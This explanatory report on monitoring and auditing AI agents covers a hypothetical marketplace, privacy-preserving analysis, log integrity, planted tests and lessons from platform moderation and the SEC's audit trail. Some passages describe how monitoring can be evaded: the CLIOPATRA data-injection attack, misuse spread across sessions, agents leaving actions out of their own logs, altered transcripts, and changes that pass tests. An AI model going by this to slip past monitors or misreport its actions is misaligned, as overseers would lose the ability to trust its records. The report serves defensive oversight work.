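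Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Its privacy protections also make mistakes harder to find. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups each study about 250,000 conversations through the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. The researchers saw only group descriptions and percentages, so they couldn't check whether a conversation was in the right group. When asked what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find a fault even in a good one, so the question needs to allow the answer "nothing notable".

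Published figures can reveal the size of a suppressed group. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, with 70% reported as low frustration and 29% as medium. The tool suppresses the remaining category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation.

### Can outsiders defeat Clio's protections?

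Before sharing the results of the 2026 studies, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. The specialists identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

The specialists worked only from the finished results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attacker who can also add conversations to the data. The researchers ran their own copy of Clio on public conversations and added 100 invented medical ones as targets. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and some symptoms, and wanted to learn the disease. The attacker could make a group's description reveal the disease by planting conversations that ended up in the same group as the target's.

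With Claude models and 1,000 conversations in the system, the attack confidently recovered the disease of about a quarter of the targets, with no wrong answers. With 100,000 conversations, the share fell to 2%. Even that rate matters, because a privacy promise normally covers everyone. These tests left out Clio's final privacy check, which Annamalai and colleagues examined separately and found unreliable.

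Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when the study would run or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be included in a random sample of a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know a study's design in advance.

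Anthropic's argument is reasonable for its own service but would be weaker on an open marketplace, where an agent can easily produce hundreds of events a day. A minimum group size of 50 protects the woman in Leeds only if the other 49 members are real people. If one attacker controls all 49, she is effectively alone in the group.

### Differential privacy

Clio has no mathematical privacy guarantee because such guarantees are hard to apply to its free-text output. *Urania* (2025) presents the first system for summarising conversations that has one. The system uses only keywords that several conversations share, which limits oversight because a word found in just one new scam would never appear.

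The guarantee is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. A calculation that includes randomness has this property if, for any two datasets that differ only by one person's records and any set of results *S*,

P(result in *S* with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result in *S* without the person),

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength, and smaller values protect more. At ε = 0.5, including someone's records can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. An observer who sees the result therefore learns little about whether that person's records were there.

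For a count, the usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of

√2 × (the most one person can change the count) ÷ ε.

If each person counts once and ε is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 1 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 2.8. An error of that size is trivial in a count of 10,000 people who booked hotels in Lisbon, but it makes a count of three people with hijacked agents useless. The noise will move the count by more than three 22% of the time, so the published figure could easily be zero or six.

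The count needs more noise when one person runs many agents. For example, the marketplace might allow 20 agents per person, each producing up to 200 events a day.

| What the marketplace counts | Most one person can change it | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2.8 |
| Agents | 20 | 57 |
| Events | 4,000 | 11,300 |

If the marketplace added only enough noise to hide one agent, someone with 20 agents would have an effective ε of 10. Their presence could then make some results about 22,000 times as likely, so the noise would hardly protect them. Counting people instead of agents avoids the problem, but the marketplace must know which agents belong to the same person. Labels that hide this link make it harder to calculate the right amount of noise.

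Repeated publication also weakens privacy protection. Under the standard rule, the ε values of separate publications add up, so publishing a count every day at ε = 0.5 brings the total to 15 after 30 days. To keep the month's total at 0.5, the marketplace would have to increase the noise in each daily count of people to a standard deviation of about 85.

Differential privacy conflicts with finding rare offenders, and better software cannot remove that conflict. Suppose an alarm has a 0.1% chance of sounding on a day without fraud. If the alarm satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.5, the arrival of one fraudster can raise that chance to at most 0.165%. Twelve fraudsters can raise it by a factor of at most e⁶, or about 400, to roughly 40%. Such an alarm might find a ring of a dozen people, but it can't reliably find one person, because differential privacy requires it to give almost the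 same result whether or not that person is there. The marketplace can use differential privacy for the statistics it publishes, but its detectors need access to individual records.

### Who may see named records

Since some staff must see individual records, the marketplace has to control which ones they see. Chan and colleagues propose limiting how detailed the records are and how many each person can see. They distinguish aggregated records, records without identities, and identifiable records. Someone might have access to all records of one type, only to the results of approved searches, or only to particular records they can justify requesting. For identifiable records, an independent third party could decide whether to grant access.

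| Detail | Who sees it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy counts and descriptions of groups | The public and researchers | A limit on the total ε |
| Single traces with codes instead of names | Reviewers | Only assigned cases; the system logs every search |
| The name of the principal | Investigators of a particular case | An outside adjudicator approves each request |

The middle level needs strict limits because, as the A17 example shows, a trace without a name can still identify someone. If reviewers could search freely for customers near Headingley, they could identify someone the way the colleague did.

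Approval doesn't have to slow an emergency response, because staff can use an agent's code to stop it and request the name later. It also isn't very expensive. Of the 1,405 cases that reach the marketplace's reviewers each day, about 405 are real. If a tenth of those require a name and each request takes half an hour to judge, three adjudicators could handle them.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that users, or representatives accountable to them, could control the data through a trust. This would prevent the marketplace from approving its own requests, but investigators would depend on the trust to respond quickly.

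### Whether monitoring needs stored logs

Monitoring that checks each act and then deletes the record leaves nothing for a thief to steal or a government to demand. It can check simple limits, such as the £600 cap, and detect some patterns. For example, to spot a burst of similar reviews, the marketplace could count how often each wording appears and delete the reviews' other details.

Checking requests separately works badly when the harmful pattern is hard to see in any one of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will succeed. Checked separately, most of these look like isolated failures. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that requests can also look like ordinary research individually but reveal an attempted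 cyberattack when read together.

Stored logs matter most for disputes, such as the one over the Lisbon booking, and for harms that nobody anticipated, such as those OpenAI found by searching the records of old runs. Investigators would have had nothing to examine in either case if the companies had discarded the records, so investigation requires stored logs, at least for consequential acts. That doesn't mean the monitoring company must hold them or that its staff must be able to read them.

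### No-retention contracts

Many businesses that build agents on another company's model pay for "zero data retention", under which the model provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's replies. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its strongest new models and required customers to accept 30 days of storage. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI responded in August with a system meant to make such storage unnecessary. Anthropic then announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and began offering some customers zero retention again until the alternative was ready.

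OpenAI and Anthropic see the problem in much the same way. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks under these contracts examine each interaction separately, while some serious risks appear only across several interactions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and immediately discarding it isn't enough, because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts.

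The table shows the main terms as of late November 2026, taken from OpenAI's guide to its data controls and Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which sets the rules for its strongest models.

| Contract | Where the content is | What the provider can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | With OpenAI, normally for up to 30 days | Patterns across stored requests |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nowhere at OpenAI after processing | Each interaction separately |
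| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | Patterns across related interactions, by software only |
| Anthropic's strongest models, default | With Anthropic or the cloud provider for at least 30 days | Patterns across requests; approved staff can read flagged content |
| Anthropic's strongest models, temporary zero retention | Not stored after processing | Each request as it arrives |
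| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | Patterns over a rolling period, by software; flags go to the customer |

Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and it can withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate a severe risk. Under its zero-retention contracts, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it may know that a request looked dangerous without being able to reread it.

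Zero retention also fits agents poorly, because an agent that works over several days needs to remember what it has done. OpenAI's service for running agents isn't eligible for it and keeps an agent's data until the customer deletes it. Mistral's *Zero data retention* likewise limits the option to requests that need no stored data.

The newer systems are better for privacy, but they leave the provider dependent on its customers. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected risk and can block the customer, but it sees the content only if the customer shares it. With Anthropic's system, the customer's own staff review the flags. That works well if a thief has stolen a bank's login, since the bank wants to know. If the customer is the wrongdoer, the flag may mainly warn them to hide the evidence. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by the OpenAI engineer Tetali,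 lists appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems of such designs.

These contracts bind only the model provider. The deployer of the Lisbon agent could buy zero retention and still keep every message the woman sent, so the contract does little for her privacy. For the same reason, the marketplace can require deployers to keep records of consequential acts even if their model provider retains nothing.

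## Auditing the records and the monitoring

The marketplace can require deployers to keep records of consequential acts, but someone has to check that they do. An auditor must check whether the records are unaltered, whether they are complete, and whether the monitoring detects what matters. Each check needs its own method, because an unaltered log can still omit events.

### Detecting altered records

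In a hash chain, each record contains a hash of the record before it. The table shows three records from the Lisbon booking, with short invented codes in place of the real 64-character hashes.

| Record | Content | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sub-agent 5c1 may spend up to £250 | None | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 5c1 accepts £230, "free cancellation until Friday" | 3fa1 | 91c7 |
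| 3 | Payment of £230 | 91c7 | e05d |

Suppose the deployer later removes "until Friday" from record 2. The hash of that record becomes, say, 4b22, which no longer matches the 91c7 stored in record 3. The deployer could write 4b22 into record 3, which would change that record's hash, and in a longer log could recalculate every later record in the same way. An auditor can detect these changes only if someone outside the company already holds the last hash, e05d. The auditor would also need that hash to detect the deletion of record 3, because the first two records would still match.

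*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a standard log format based on such a chain. Each session should end with a count of its records and a hash covering all of them, which the operator can store elsewhere. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the recorder must also write one entry before each payment and another after it. The first entry is evidence that the permission check came before the payment.

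Requests to delete personal data complicate the audit. In Sharif's format, a "tombstone" replaces the deleted record and keeps its old hash, so checking software can accept the gap. A dishonest deployer could remove an embarrassing record in the same way, so the auditor should match every tombstone to a deletion request. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) suggests encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and destroying the key on request. The hashes cover the encrypted text, which would stay in the log unchanged. Zhang has not yet built this.

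### Proving that one record is in the log

To check an early record against the last hash in a chain, an auditor has to rehash every record after it. For one day on the marketplace, that could mean rehashing 200 million records, or 200 GB of data. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. With the same three records, it works as follows.

1. The software hashes each record, giving A, B and C.
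2. It joins A and B and hashes the result, giving D.
3. It joins D and C and hashes the result, giving the root, a single hash that depends on all three records.

To prove that record 2 is in the log, the marketplace gives the auditor the record, A and C. The auditor hashes the record to get B, combines A and B to get D, and combines D and C to get the root. If the result matches the root the auditor already holds, record 2 is in the log unaltered.

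Each additional level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold. Twenty-eight levels are enough for 268 million records, so proving that one record is among 200 million takes about

28 hashes × 32 bytes = 896 bytes.

The marketplace could send this proof to the woman in Leeds with her receipt, without showing her anyone else's records. A similar list of hashes, called a consistency proof, can show that today's log begins with an unchanged copy of yesterday's.

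### Holding the operator to one version

The marketplace could still keep two logs with valid proofs, one with "until Friday" for the customer and one without it for the auditor. To prevent this, an outside organisation called a witness can receive each new root, check that the new log extends the old one, and sign the root. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains that witnesses working together can give all users the same view of a log's history.

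One witness may not be enough. A witness's signature shows only that this witness has seen no conflicting version, as noted in a 2022 discussion on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that develops public logs. Users can therefore require signatures from several witnesses before they trust a proof under the specification *tlog cosignature*.

The witnesses don't need the records themselves. In a draft by Mih (2026), the operator keeps its own log and sends the witness only signed checkpoints, which are short statements of the log's state at a given time. This also helps privacy. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that registering a single record reveals that an interaction took place at that moment, even if the register contains only a hash. If the marketplace sent a checkpoint every ten minutes, each one would cover about 1.4 million events and reveal almost nothing about any of them. But the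 marketplace would have up to ten minutes to alter a record unnoticed before the next checkpoint.

### What these protections cost

In the first version of the draft, Sharif estimated that hashing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds. At 200 million records a day, that is 400,000 seconds of computing, or about five processor cores running continuously. A marketplace with a million active agents can easily supply this.

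Zhang built a working recorder, PunkGo, for agents on personal computers. PunkGo recorded a typical action in about 1.3 milliseconds and could handle about 400 actions a second. When Zhang bypassed the program and changed the third of five stored events, the proof for that event failed, as it should. In a log of 10,000 events, a proof took 448 bytes.

PunkGo could not serve the marketplace, which produces nearly six times as many events a second as PunkGo can record. It also reloads every stored hash each time it adds a record, which made a test with 100,000 entries impractical. This is a fault in the program, not in Merkle trees. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses them for billions of certificates.

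*Auditable Agents* grades the protection of records from level 0, where anyone with access can change a record unnoticed, to level 3, where signatures let outsiders check the log. The paper's own tool, Aegis, reached level 3. It checks each tool call before the call runs, which added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. That is negligible when a model takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a miss rate as high as about 6% on similar attacks. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and at that rate it would flag 2.4 million harmless events a day on the marketplace. The researchers tested their tools separately and have not yet run a complete audit.

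They also hid a statistical pattern in each agent's output to identify which agent wrote a text after its logs had disappeared. With every agent identifier removed, the method named the right agent 22–24% of the time. That is better than the 0–4% of the alternatives they tested, but far too low to replace a log.

### Finding what a log leaves out

Even a perfect hash chain can omit events, because it protects only what someone wrote into it. Sharif acknowledges that an agent that keeps its own log could leave out an action without anyone outside noticing, and recommends a separate recorder for agents with a verified identity. METR's discovery of altered transcripts in the Hugging Face case supports that advice. PunkGo records what agents claim to have done and omits actions that it refused. Sharif's format includes refusals and the reasons for them. The marketplace should record them too,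 since repeated refusals may come from an agent looking for a way around its limits.

To test whether a log is complete, an auditor can compare it with one that another organisation keeps. This is called reconciliation. Suppose the marketplace recorded 50,000 purchases by one deployer's agents last week, and 48,500 of them also appear in the deployer's log. The deployer's coverage is

48,500 ÷ 50,000 = 97%,

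and the mismatch rate is 3%. The auditor should also look for mismatches in the other direction.

| Mismatch | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Only the marketplace has the purchase | The deployer's software failed, the deployer hid the purchase, or a thief used the agent's key |
| Only the deployer has it | The purchase failed, the agent reported something it had not done, or the marketplace lost the record |
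| Both have it, but the details differ | The clocks or currencies differ, or someone changed a record |

Matching records by a shared number, such as confirmation 88213 for the Lisbon room, helps the auditor avoid false mismatches. The auditor should then check whether the 1,500 missing purchases have anything in common. If they all happened during one hour, a crash is likely. The deployer has more to explain if they all went to one hotel, even though its overall coverage is still 97%.

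Reconciliation covers only what both organisations could have seen, so the marketplace cannot confirm which emails an agent read before it made a booking. The comparison also fails if the two companies collude. Somebody currently has to see both logs, and *Auditable Agents* lists as an open problem how several companies could reach a joint finding without any of them seeing the whole record.

Even a log that includes every event may lack a field the auditor needs, such as whether a human approved the action. *Auditable Agents* therefore allows three answers to whether an agent followed a rule: yes, no, and undecidable. The auditor should go through the marketplace's rules and count how many can be decided from the records.

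### Planting test cases

Complete records are of little use if the monitoring misses the harm they show. An auditor can measure how often this happens by planting harmless cases with known answers. For example, 30 test agents could praise an invented hotel in similar words. The hotel would always appear fully booked, so no customer could lose money on it. In another test, an agent with permission to spend £250 could pay £400 into the auditor's own account.

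1. The auditor writes down the planned cases and gives a hash of the list to a witness, so that nobody can later drop the failures.
2. The test agents act at random times. The reviewers don't know about the tests, but one senior manager does and can stop a test that starts to affect customers.
3. The auditor notes whether each case reached a reviewer, how long it took, and which step failed if it did not.
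4. The marketplace labels the test events and leaves them out of its prevalence estimates.

If the marketplace's monitoring works as assumed earlier, 81 of 100 planted cases should reach a reviewer. A result of 81 would be compatible with a true rate of about 72–87%. The rate for real harms is probably lower, because the auditor can plant only the kinds of harm that somebody has thought of. Staff may also tune the detectors to past tests, so each round needs new cases.

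*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of AI models that review other agents' work. It presents AgentMonBench, a set of 300 software-engineering examples. For one part, the researchers planted 500 changes in 100 software projects. Each change broke a documented behaviour but passed the project's existing tests, much as an evaluation program might quietly switch to more lenient scoring. The researchers wrote an extra test for each change to confirm that it had the intended effect.

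Eight models then looked for the changes. Their explanations of what had changed scored between 0.13 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best score rose to 0.73 with a tool that organises the evidence into a graph of related behaviours.

Another part of AgentMonBench uses real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The models saw only the part of the session before the objection and had to find the decision that prompted it. Across three models, the share of sessions in which they cited at least one correct piece of evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third.

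Finding evidence in coding sessions is a different task from flagging fraud, so these figures don't transfer directly to the marketplace. But the marketplace's traces are also long, averaging 100,000 tokens, so the assumption that its stronger model catches 90% of real cases now looks optimistic. Planted cases of different lengths would test that assumption.

### Timing a reconstruction

Investigators must also be able to explain a case quickly once they find it. In a timed drill, the auditor picks a past event at random and asks staff to establish who acted, for whom, with whom, under what permission and with what effect. Some events should be several months old, and some should involve two deployers.

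Drills work well with planted cases, because the auditor ran the agents and knows the right answers. The results should include the drills that staff never finished. If staff solve 12 of 20 cases in a median of 40 minutes and give up on the other eight, the median alone makes the records look much better than they are.

### Estimating what nobody found

Planted cases show how well the monitoring detects harms the auditor can imagine. To estimate how many real incidents the monitoring missed, the auditor can compare the incidents it found with reports from customers, researchers and other outsiders. For example, if the monitoring found 80 incidents in a year and outsiders reported 50, with 20 incidents in both groups, the monitoring missed 30 of the incidents that outsiders reported.

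| | Outsiders reported it | Outsiders did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring found it | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Monitoring missed it | 30 | 90 (estimated) | 120 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The monitoring found 20 of the 50 incidents that outsiders reported, or 40%. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total is

80 ÷ 0.4 = 200.

The two sources together found 110 of an estimated 200, so both missed about 90. Researchers use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate missing log entries. With numbers this small, chance alone makes any total from about 140 to 250 plausible.

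The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, so that the monitoring is as likely to find an incident that outsiders report as one they don't. But both tend to notice conspicuous incidents, which often makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Splitting the incidents by type reduces this error. Suppose the monitoring found 50 floods of spam and outsiders reported 32, with 16 in common, which gives an estimated total of 100. For less conspicuous frauds, the figures are 30, 18 and 4, which gives 135. The new total is 235, which means neither source noticed about 125 of the incidents.

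The estimate can also be too high. If the monitoring stops a fraud before anyone loses money, no customer has a reason to report it, so the overlap between complaints and alerts is too small. To limit this, the auditor could count only incidents that had already affected someone. The overlap is also too small if the auditor fails to recognise that a complaint and an alert concern the same incident. If the auditor matched only 15 of the 20 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 200 to 267.

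If the monitoring catches 81% of planted cases but only 40% of the incidents that outsiders report, the planted cases are probably too easy. The 30 reported incidents that the monitoring missed would be good models for the next round of tests.

### Who can audit, and with what access

Some checks need little access. A customer can verify the proof for her own booking, and researchers can confirm that the marketplace's checkpoints are consistent without seeing any records. Reconciliation requires logs from both the marketplace and the deployer, and planted tests require permission to break the marketplace's rules without warning its reviewers. An outsider needs a contract or legal powers to do either.

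The marketplace's own audit team could get this access most easily, but its managers may not welcome bad results. An outside firm is more independent, though it may soften its findings if the marketplace can replace it the following year. A fixed term of several years and a duty to publish the main results would make the firm harder to pressure. The marketplace may also limit what the firm sees, as OpenAI did with METR. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms.

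The auditor must also choose which records to examine, and should draw a random sample only after the marketplace has sent its checkpoint to the witnesses. If the marketplace knew the sample in advance, it could alter those records before committing to the log.

### Acceptance measures

*Auditable Agents* proposes measuring the share of actions that appear in the record, the delay before someone detects a violation, and the share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility. It gives no guidance on what results are good enough, so the pass marks below are judgements for the example marketplace, where a severe attack could unfold within hours. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey suggests that many deployers would fail the mark for complete chains of responsibility today.

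| Measure | How the auditor tests it | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Compare the marketplace's purchases, payments and posts with each deployer's log | 99% for every deployer, with no type of event missing |
| Time to detect | Plant severe cases and time how long they take to reach a reviewer's decision | 80% within 30 minutes |
| Time to reconstruct | Run drills on random past events, including some that involve two deployers | 90% within an hour for the agent, its task and its permission |
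| Share attributed to a principal | Pick random consequential events, including those of undeclared agents, and ask whose agent it was | 95% within three days |

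## What content moderation and market surveillance teach

Social networks have moderated billions of posts a day for years, and American regulators can follow every order for listed shares from the investor's broker to the exchange. Both systems handle far more activity than people can review, though neither was designed for agents. Social networks have more experience of measuring harm and correcting mistakes, and stock-market regulators of joining records held by different companies.

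### How social networks find and measure bad posts

On Facebook, software checks posts as people publish them. It removes some automatically and sends less certain cases to human reviewers, who also judge posts that users report. Users can usually appeal the removal of their posts, and Facebook's owner, Meta, restores a post if it decides the removal was a mistake.

For each rule, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives the amount of content the company acted on, the share it found before anyone reported it, and the numbers of appeals and restored posts. It also gives the prevalence of violating content, which Meta, like Pinterest, measures as a share of views. Meta estimates this share by having people judge a random sample of views.

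Removal counts alone can mislead, because they can fall while the prevalence of harmful content rises. In early 2025 Meta limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that removals of hateful posts then fell sharply. Over the same months, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in March, and one quarter is too short to show whether the new policy was responsible.

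Fake accounts are an even better example. Meta (2026) reports acting against 692 million of them on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, yet their estimated share of daily users rose from 4% to 5%.

Meta also estimates how often its enforcement is correct. In its report for the first half of 2026, it put this at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven on Facebook is a mistake. Such errors look much rarer when measured against all posts. In late 2025, Meta reported that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake, but that it had wrongly removed less than one in 1,000 of all posts published (quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*). Both figures can be true because Meta leaves most posts up, but the first will matter more to people whose posts were removed.

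The same report showed more nudity and violence on both sites. Meta attributed the increase largely to changes in reviewers' training and workflows, which affected how they labelled the samples. A marketplace can check for this effect by having reviewers relabel an old sample whenever their instructions change. Meta will soon need a similar check, because its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would help measure prevalence in its next reports.

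### The EU's public record of decisions

Meta chooses what goes into its own reports, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, also requires platforms to explain individual decisions. A platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, has to send the user a statement of reasons that gives the rule it applied, the facts behind the decision and whether software made it. The platform also sends a copy without personal data to a public database run by the European Commission.

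In early September 2026, the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements in the database from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Most have little to do with social media. Maynard, in *DSA Transparency Database*, sorted the statements by platform and found that a few marketplaces dominate, with Google Shopping alone delisting hundreds of millions of products in a month. The total is therefore almost useless as a measure of harm.

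Early studies found problems with the data's quality. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) analysed 131 million statements from November 2023 and found some gains in transparency, but judged compliance to be poor because the database's design left platforms a lot of discretion. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million records from eight large social networks with the companies' own reports and found many inconsistencies, with X the most inconsistent.

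It is now easier to compare a platform's periodic reports with its entries in the database, because platforms must write the reports in a common machine-readable format and the European Commission has matched the format's categories to those in the database. For example, a researcher can add up a platform's statements about scams and check the result against the total in its report. This can't show whether a decision was right, because the database doesn't include the removed post. The database also doesn't cover harmful posts that the platform missed.

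The DSA requires more of platforms with over 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the risks their services create, for example to children or elections, and pay for an independent audit. According to Tremau, a company that sells moderation services, the first published audits covered 2024.

These platforms must also give vetted researchers access to internal data. Researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the platform is based, and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, need the data to study a risk covered by the Act, and can keep it secure. The regulator decides, and the platform has 15 days to ask for changes, but only if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. METR, by contrast, could study the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access.

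Researchers have a separate right to access public data. The Commission enforced it in December 2025 by fining X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

### Appeals outside the company

Users in the EU can take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body without going to court. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. The error rate across all platform decisions is lower, because people tend to appeal the ones that look most mistaken. Still, internal reviews had often failed to correct errors that outsiders recognised.

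Account suspensions are harder to review than single posts. The Appeals Centre, one of the dispute bodies, found that in the vast majority of suspension cases it handled from April 2025 to March 2026, platforms did not supply the content it needed for an independent review. Banning an agent would raise the same difficulty, since the marketplace would usually base the ban on a history of acts, many of them private.

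### When an agent platform falls under the Act

The DSA predates agent platforms and has no special rules for them, so its general definitions apply. It defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and makes it available to the public. A marketplace with public listings and reviews would qualify if it served people in the EU, and so would a social network for agents such as Moltbook. A service that only carried private messages between agents would not qualify.

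Companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of at most €10 million are exempt from most of the duties on platforms. The others must publish their user numbers every six months, and the European Commission uses these numbers to decide which platforms are very large.

Those numbers are a poor guide to agent activity. The Act counts people and companies as users, so somebody who runs 20 agents counts once. Platforms may also leave out automated visitors if they can do so without extra tracking. The example marketplace, with a million agents, would be far below the 45 million threshold. It would have to give reasons for its decisions and handle complaints, but it would not have to carry out a yearly risk assessment, undergo an outside audit or give researchers access to its internal data.

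The Act also leaves it unclear who should receive the reasons when a marketplace blocks an agent. Both the deployer and the principal use the service in some sense, so the marketplace would be wise to notify both.

### One audit trail for the stock market

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 1,000 points and recovered within the hour, as WatersTechnology's *The Consolidated Audit Trail faces an uncertain fate* recounts. More than 19 billion shares changed hands that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC proposes uniform 'audit trail'*. Dozens of regulators then took four months to reconstruct a few hours of high-speed trading. Thomases, in *A Step in the Right Direction*, blames the separate records of the exchanges and their regulator, which didn't match and were sometimes wrong.

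Twenty days after this "flash crash", the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, proposed a single record of all orders. The final rule, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (Federal Register, 2012), was meant to let regulators track orders across every market without piecing together incomplete data from many systems.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that regulators could not reliably match two sets of records if they had no identifier in common, a problem that an investigator of the Lisbon booking would recognise. One of the main older systems, the electronic "blue sheets", also covers only completed trades, so it reveals little about spoofing, in which traders place orders they intend to cancel to mislead others about demand.

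The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, connects the records as follows.

1. A broker receives an order and reports it with an order number and a code for the customer's account.
2. When the broker sends the order to an exchange, both report the handover with details that let the system match their reports.
3. The exchange reports each trade, change or cancellation.
4. The central system follows the matching numbers from one report to the next and gives the whole chain a single identifier.
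5. A separate part of the system converts a scrambled version of the customer's tax number into a customer code, which is the same at every broker.

The customer code lets regulators follow one customer's trades across different brokers. Brokers have to look out for unregistered "large traders", but an industry group told the SEC that this doesn't work because a broker can't see what a customer does through other brokers. A similar code on the example marketplace would expose the hotel owner with 500 review accounts, provided the owner had to prove their identity to open each one.

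CAT's designers planned for 58 billion records a day. In 2024 it received 154 trillion events, and with 252 trading days in a year, the daily average was

154 trillion ÷ 252 ≈ 611 billion.

That is more than ten times the planned volume and about 3,000 times that of the example marketplace. The SEC had expected CAT to cost $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges initially approved a 2025 budget of over $248 million. After cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

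Dividing this by the number of events in 2024 gives roughly $1 per million events. At that rate, the marketplace's 200 million daily events would cost $200 a day. In practice the marketplace would pay a higher rate, because CAT spreads its fixed costs over a huge volume and its records consist of short, standard fields. But the volume of agent activity alone would not prevent companies from building a shared trail.

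Getting platforms to agree on a shared audit trail might be difficult, as it was for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which records trading in US securities markets. The SEC proposed CAT in 2010, adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016, but the exchanges didn't declare it complete until July 2024. One of the bodies that run CAT complained that four groups of exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes on its operating committee and could impose costs on everyone else. In 2025 a court struck down the SEC's order on how to share those costs.

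### The fight over names

The original plan required CAT to hold social security numbers, dates of birth, names and addresses. In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it let them stop collecting Americans' names, addresses and years of birth. In January 2026 it extended this exemption to foreigners and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data they already held.

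Removing customers' names from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has protected the names there. Regulators can still follow a customer's trades by code, but they have to ask a broker for the name through the older blue-sheet system. Brokers have ten business days to answer, and the system has risks of its own. One commenter told the SEC that a single answer could contain hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers.

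The dispute continued after investors' names were removed from CAT. In July 2026, leaked SEC case files prompted the American Securities Association, a trade group, to demand the removal of investor identifiers too, as Randall (2026) reported in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*. The SEC has also asked what would stop one of its own staff from using CAT to monitor a person out of political or personal hostility, a risk that better defences against outside hackers would not reduce.

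On 20 November the SEC proposed to run CAT itself and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data as now, but directly to the SEC or a company it appoints (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Comments are due by 25 January 2027 (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*), so the 29 exchanges and associations remain responsible for CAT for now.

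The proposal would also require most trading firms' clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of official time. The example marketplace could easily copy this rule. When two clocks might differ by a second, an investigator matching records by time had about 4,600 candidate events. If each clock were accurate to 50 milliseconds, the two could differ by at most a tenth of a second, leaving about 460 candidates.

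### How far the comparisons go

| | Social media post | Share order | Agent's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | Usually the public | The broker, the exchange and regulators | Often only the companies involved |
| What a reviewer examines | One post | An order from start to finish | A chain of events across several companies |
| What makes it wrong | Mostly its content | Deception or a forbidden pattern of trading | Lack of authority, or a harmful effect |
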